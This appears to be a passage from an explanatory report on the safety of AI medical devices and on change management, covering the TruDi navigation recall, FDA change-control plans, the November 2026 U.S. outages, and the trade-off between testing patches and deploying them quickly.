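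To find the cause, an investigator would need the number of operations performed with each software version. For each injury, the investigator would also need a record of the instrument position shown on the screen and independent evidence of its actual position, such as a scan. The control structure would also help, because Acclarent described AI that plans a path, while most of the reports allege a wrong instrument position. The AI is a more likely explanation for a wrong position if path planning and instrument tracking share code or data, since a change to one could then have disturbed the other.

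### The 2023 curette recall

One TruDi fault has a clearer explanation. In September 2023, Acclarent warned hospitals that TruDi could show the tip of its own curette, a small surgical scoop for scraping away tissue, in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) limits the problem to two curette models used with two builds of software version 2.3.1. The recall covered 141 units. The possible harms included a leak of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull.

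The FDA listed the cause of the recall as "Software Design Change". Its notice does not mention AI, describe the change, or connect the fault to any particular operation. The recall therefore neither supports the claim that AI caused the injuries in the lawsuits nor rules it out. The FDA can also revise its finding until a recall ends.

The recall is still good evidence about managing changes. Acclarent told hospitals to keep their curettes but not to use them with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. The fix changed the software but not the instrument, so the hazard depended on the combination of the two. Navigation software commonly calculates the position of an instrument's tip from a sensor elsewhere on the instrument, so it needs the correct dimensions of each instrument model. An interface inventory would have a row for every compatible instrument, and a change to the software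 that calculates or displays positions would require checking each one again. A simple test is to place each instrument's tip on a known point and compare that point with the position shown on the screen.

### Recalls and incident reports for other AI devices

Reuters also describes a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* by researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, who linked 182 recalls to 60 medical devices that use AI. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after the FDA had authorised the device, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules.

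Early recalls of AI medical devices could mean that manufacturers tested them too little before selling them. Reuters notes that most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients before they go on sale. But AI devices are also newer on average, because the number the FDA has authorised has doubled since 2022. A device that has been on sale for 18 months cannot yet have been recalled in its third year, so a group of newer devices will have a high share of early recalls even if they are no less safe. A fair comparison would follow AI devices and similar devices without AI for the same length of time.

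A recall of an AI device is also not necessarily caused by its AI. TruDi is an AI device, but the curette notice does not attribute the fault to a model. The same caution applies to incident reports. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and at least 115 of them (about 8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. However, a report may describe a software fault without mentioning software.

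*More than algorithms* (2023), by David Lyell and colleagues, classifies by cause 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices that were reported to the FDA between 2015 and October 2021. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% came from the way people used a device, but these were about four times as likely as the others to harm someone. Both results support examining the data a model receives and how people use the device. But these percentages depend on what people notice and choose to report, and a clinician can spot a blurred image more easily than a subtle error in a model's answer.

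Manufacturers and users may classify the same event differently. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal event and that none of the reports involved patient harm. It also told Reuters that some of the incidents came from the display of data rather than the AI. It had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some of them.

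Even if Medtronic is right, a display that confuses its users is a problem with the whole product. Like the invented forklift's original camera model, the monitors' AI reduces false alerts from an existing detector. Medtronic acknowledges in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms, so a team assessing it would have to count the true alerts it removes as well as the false ones.

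### Pre-approved change plans

A US manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits devices that change rarely, but it discourages manufacturers from retraining a model every few months, even to correct a known weakness. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make, the FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

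The FDA's guidance for medical devices divides a plan into three parts. The hypothetical forklift's engineers could use the same parts in a contract with the supplier of the camera model.

| Part of the plan | Purpose | Invented example for the camera model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Lists the specific changes allowed | Retraining on new images of plastic wrap, with the same inputs and outputs |
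| Modification protocol | Sets the data, tests, pass marks and update method for each change | Identify 95% of wrap in a fixed set of images, then run on one forklift for a week |
| Impact assessment | Weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | Check whether more messages would send the cleaner into busy aisles |

The supplier would need a new review before letting the model cancel stops again, because that change would give the model new authority rather than improve how it recognises wrap.

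The approach has a clear safety benefit, because the manufacturer has to choose the pass mark before it sees the result. It also lets a manufacturer correct a weakness sooner. Its main limit is that everyone has to foresee the interactions. A plan for navigation software would have caught a fault like the curette's only if its protocol included a test with that curette. The plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so a hospital that buys a new scanner or moves a monitor needs its own procedure. Small changes can also each pass while their effects add up. If each update may add 0.02 s to a model's response time, five could add 0.1 s, so the protocol should compare every version with the original as well as with the previous one.

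The law came too late to cover TruDi's 2021 update. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that manufacturers often get authorisation by citing earlier devices that had no AI, and that the FDA's traditional approach is "not up to the task". The US health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product.

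### The November 2026 outages

AI can also endanger an existing system without becoming part of it. In November 2026, several large American computer systems failed within about a week. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested that organisations were straining their networks by rushing to fix security flaws that AI had found. That may explain some of the failures, but they did not all have the same cause.

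| System | Date in November | Explanation | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 | A defect in a July update | None, according to Microsoft |
| Air traffic network | 13 | A router installation that flooded the network | None, according to officials |
| Internal systems of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Week of the 16th | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA; faulty patches, according to Warner's office | Possibly indirect |
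| Three large banks | Week of the 16th | Faulty patches, according to Warner's office | Possibly indirect |

#### The air traffic network

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 PM (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Airlines cancelled nearly 10,000 flights.

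Some people suspected SMART, an AI system that helps manage air traffic. The FAA had extended it nationwide three days earlier, according to Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026). As with TruDi, this timing is weak evidence that the AI was the cause. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that officials and SMART's developer denied any connection, and that the system only sends recommendations for people to consider.

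Later findings support the denial. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that the trouble began on 21 October, when a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install new equipment at a radio site in Arkansas. According to his account in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), the technician returned on 13 November without knowing that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which kept the new device from accepting its settings. The technician forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on the backup copper line.

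The companies involved describe the cause differently. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router that years of testing had not revealed and that a recent change from copper to fibre made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise replies that the new device, which it made, "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Bedford cited a bad installation and a bad configuration, as well as a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined. These accounts are largely compatible. The fibre line was faulty, but one faulty line should not have been able to disrupt most of the country's control centres.

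The contractor had already installed 68 similar devices without trouble. If each installation carried the same independent risk, 68 successes would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 4.3%, a limit far too high for work that can stop a country's air traffic. The successes were also poor evidence about the risk at a site with a damaged line. The failed attempt in October was a better warning. After a failed installation, a change procedure should require the team to go back to tracing connections, and nobody should be able to force the change through before the team knows why it failed.

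#### Microsoft 365

The day before the ground stop, email and other Microsoft services failed for customers in many countries, and recovery took about a day. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft as saying the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents".

Microsoft traced the Microsoft 365 outage to a July update for its gateway servers, which pass customers' traffic to services such as email. The update had passed its load tests and run worldwide for more than three months. It contained a defect that made tasks inside a server wait for one another. The tests missed the defect because the problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mainly on machines with fewer (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*).

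In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The company maintains that this combination would have been within normal limits without the defect. In its earlier report, Microsoft had attributed the lost capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue from the day before. This revision is a reason to wait for a final report before changing a procedure.

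With 14% of the servers gone, each of the others carries about 16% more traffic (1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16). When a server stopped responding, the system automatically moved its traffic to a healthy one, as a safeguard against the loss of a single server. The healthy server then met the same defect, so the redistribution spread the failure. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, and the rest would have needed to carry more than five times their normal traffic.

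Microsoft's usual methods for undoing a change could not quickly remove one that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour. The usual way of undoing a change can therefore stop working as later changes build on it. Keeping an off switch for every change for as long as its code is in use would create too many combinations to test, since ten independent switches have 1,024. A reasonable compromise is to keep switches for changes to shared gateways and safeguards, and to practise using them every few months.

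#### The banks and the NSA

The evidence that AI played an indirect role concerns the remaining cases. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) cites a spokesperson for Warner's team, who said botched patches were linked to the NSA failure and the "banking outages". Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a similar account from *The Washington Sun*, which relied on three unnamed people familiar with private talks between Congress, bank executives and the NSA.

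The NSA publicly described a temporary loss of service during scheduled routine maintenance and did not mention AI. Both explanations can be true, because maintenance normally includes installing patches. But Warner called his own assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) points out that his statement contained no technical findings and established no common cause. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, is therefore too strong. The later findings about the air traffic network and Microsoft do not settle what happened at the banks or the NSA, where the link to AI still depends on Warner's office and unnamed sources.

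If the account is right, every AI model involved could have worked as intended by finding real flaws. The failed assumption would be an old one, that fixes arrive slowly enough for people to test them.

### When patches arrive faster than tests

Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 security flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. Suppose a company has to test every fix separately and can complete 200 tests a month. Both that capacity and the middle row of the table are invented.

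| Fixes arriving each month | Backlog after three months | Wait for a new fix |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | None | Short |
| 400 | 600 | 3 months |
| 1,400 | 3,600 | 18 months |

A real company would not face this exact backlog, because it uses only some of Microsoft's products and receives the fixes in bundles. But bundles also make testing harder, because fixes can interact. The number of fixes has grown eightfold, from 170 to 1,400, so the number of possible pairs has grown 68-fold, from 14,365 to 979,300.

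Bundles also make faults harder to find. If one fix in a bundle of 1,400 causes a failure, engineers who rule out half of the remaining fixes with each test need up to 11 tests to identify it, compared with four for a bundle of 16. If the failure requires two fixes together, this search may not work.

The company could instead install every fix untested. Suppose that one untested fix in 500 causes an outage and that testing prevents 90% of these outages. The company would then expect about one outage every 29 months if it installed 170 tested fixes a month, compared with 2.8 outages a month if it installed 1,400 untested ones.

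Waiting has a cost too, because attackers can use a flaw until the company has fixed it. Let *u* be the chance that an untested fix causes an outage, *t* the chance after testing, *q* the daily chance that an attacker uses the flaw, and *r* the harm from an attack divided by the harm from an outage. Testing is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than *d* days:

*d* = (*u* − *t*)/(*qr*)

With the same assumed rates, *u* is 0.002 and *t* is 0.0002. If an attack does ten times as much harm as an outage, the limits are as follows.

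| Invented example | Daily chance of attack | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Payment server open to the internet | 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 days |
| Internal office system | 1 in 100,000 | 18 days |
| Machine with no outside connection | 1 in 1,000,000 | 180 days |

Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and they change. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and AI helps them find it faster. If the daily chance of an attack on the office system rose tenfold, its limit would fall from 18 days to 1.8. The limits depend just as much on the harm from a faulty patch. If a faulty patch could do as much harm as an attack, *r* would be 1 instead of 10, and every limit in the table would be ten times longer.

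Security specialists disagree about how to judge the outages. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws at machine speed while testing remains at human speed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, regards the disruption as a phase organisations have to go through. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse, and expects the number of flaws to decline eventually. His comparison is fair for systems that can shut down safely, such as an email service, but an unplanned shutdown at a hospital or in an air traffic network can itself endanger people.

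Bank of America has taken on 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Extra people can install more patches, but each patch still needs someone who knows what the affected system connects to. Amit Shah, chief executive of the software company InstaLILY AI, says the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". An up-to-date interface inventory would show that person those systems.

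A company can also reduce the danger of waiting by blocking outside connections to a vulnerable server or switching off the affected feature while the tests run. This lowers *q* and gives the team more time. The company can patch the most exposed systems first, in small groups, and leave a few hours between groups so that any failure has only a few possible causes. An urgent patch may justify shorter tests, but the team should still trace what it affects, prepare a way to undo it and watch for the agreed warning signs.

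In the hypothetical forklift example, suppose an AI tool finds a flaw in the safety controller that someone on the warehouse's wireless network could exploit. An untested patch could stop the brakes from working, so the engineers should not install it the same day. They can disconnect the controllers from the network, run the forklifts more slowly under local control, and repeat the braking tests on one patched forklift before patching the other nine.
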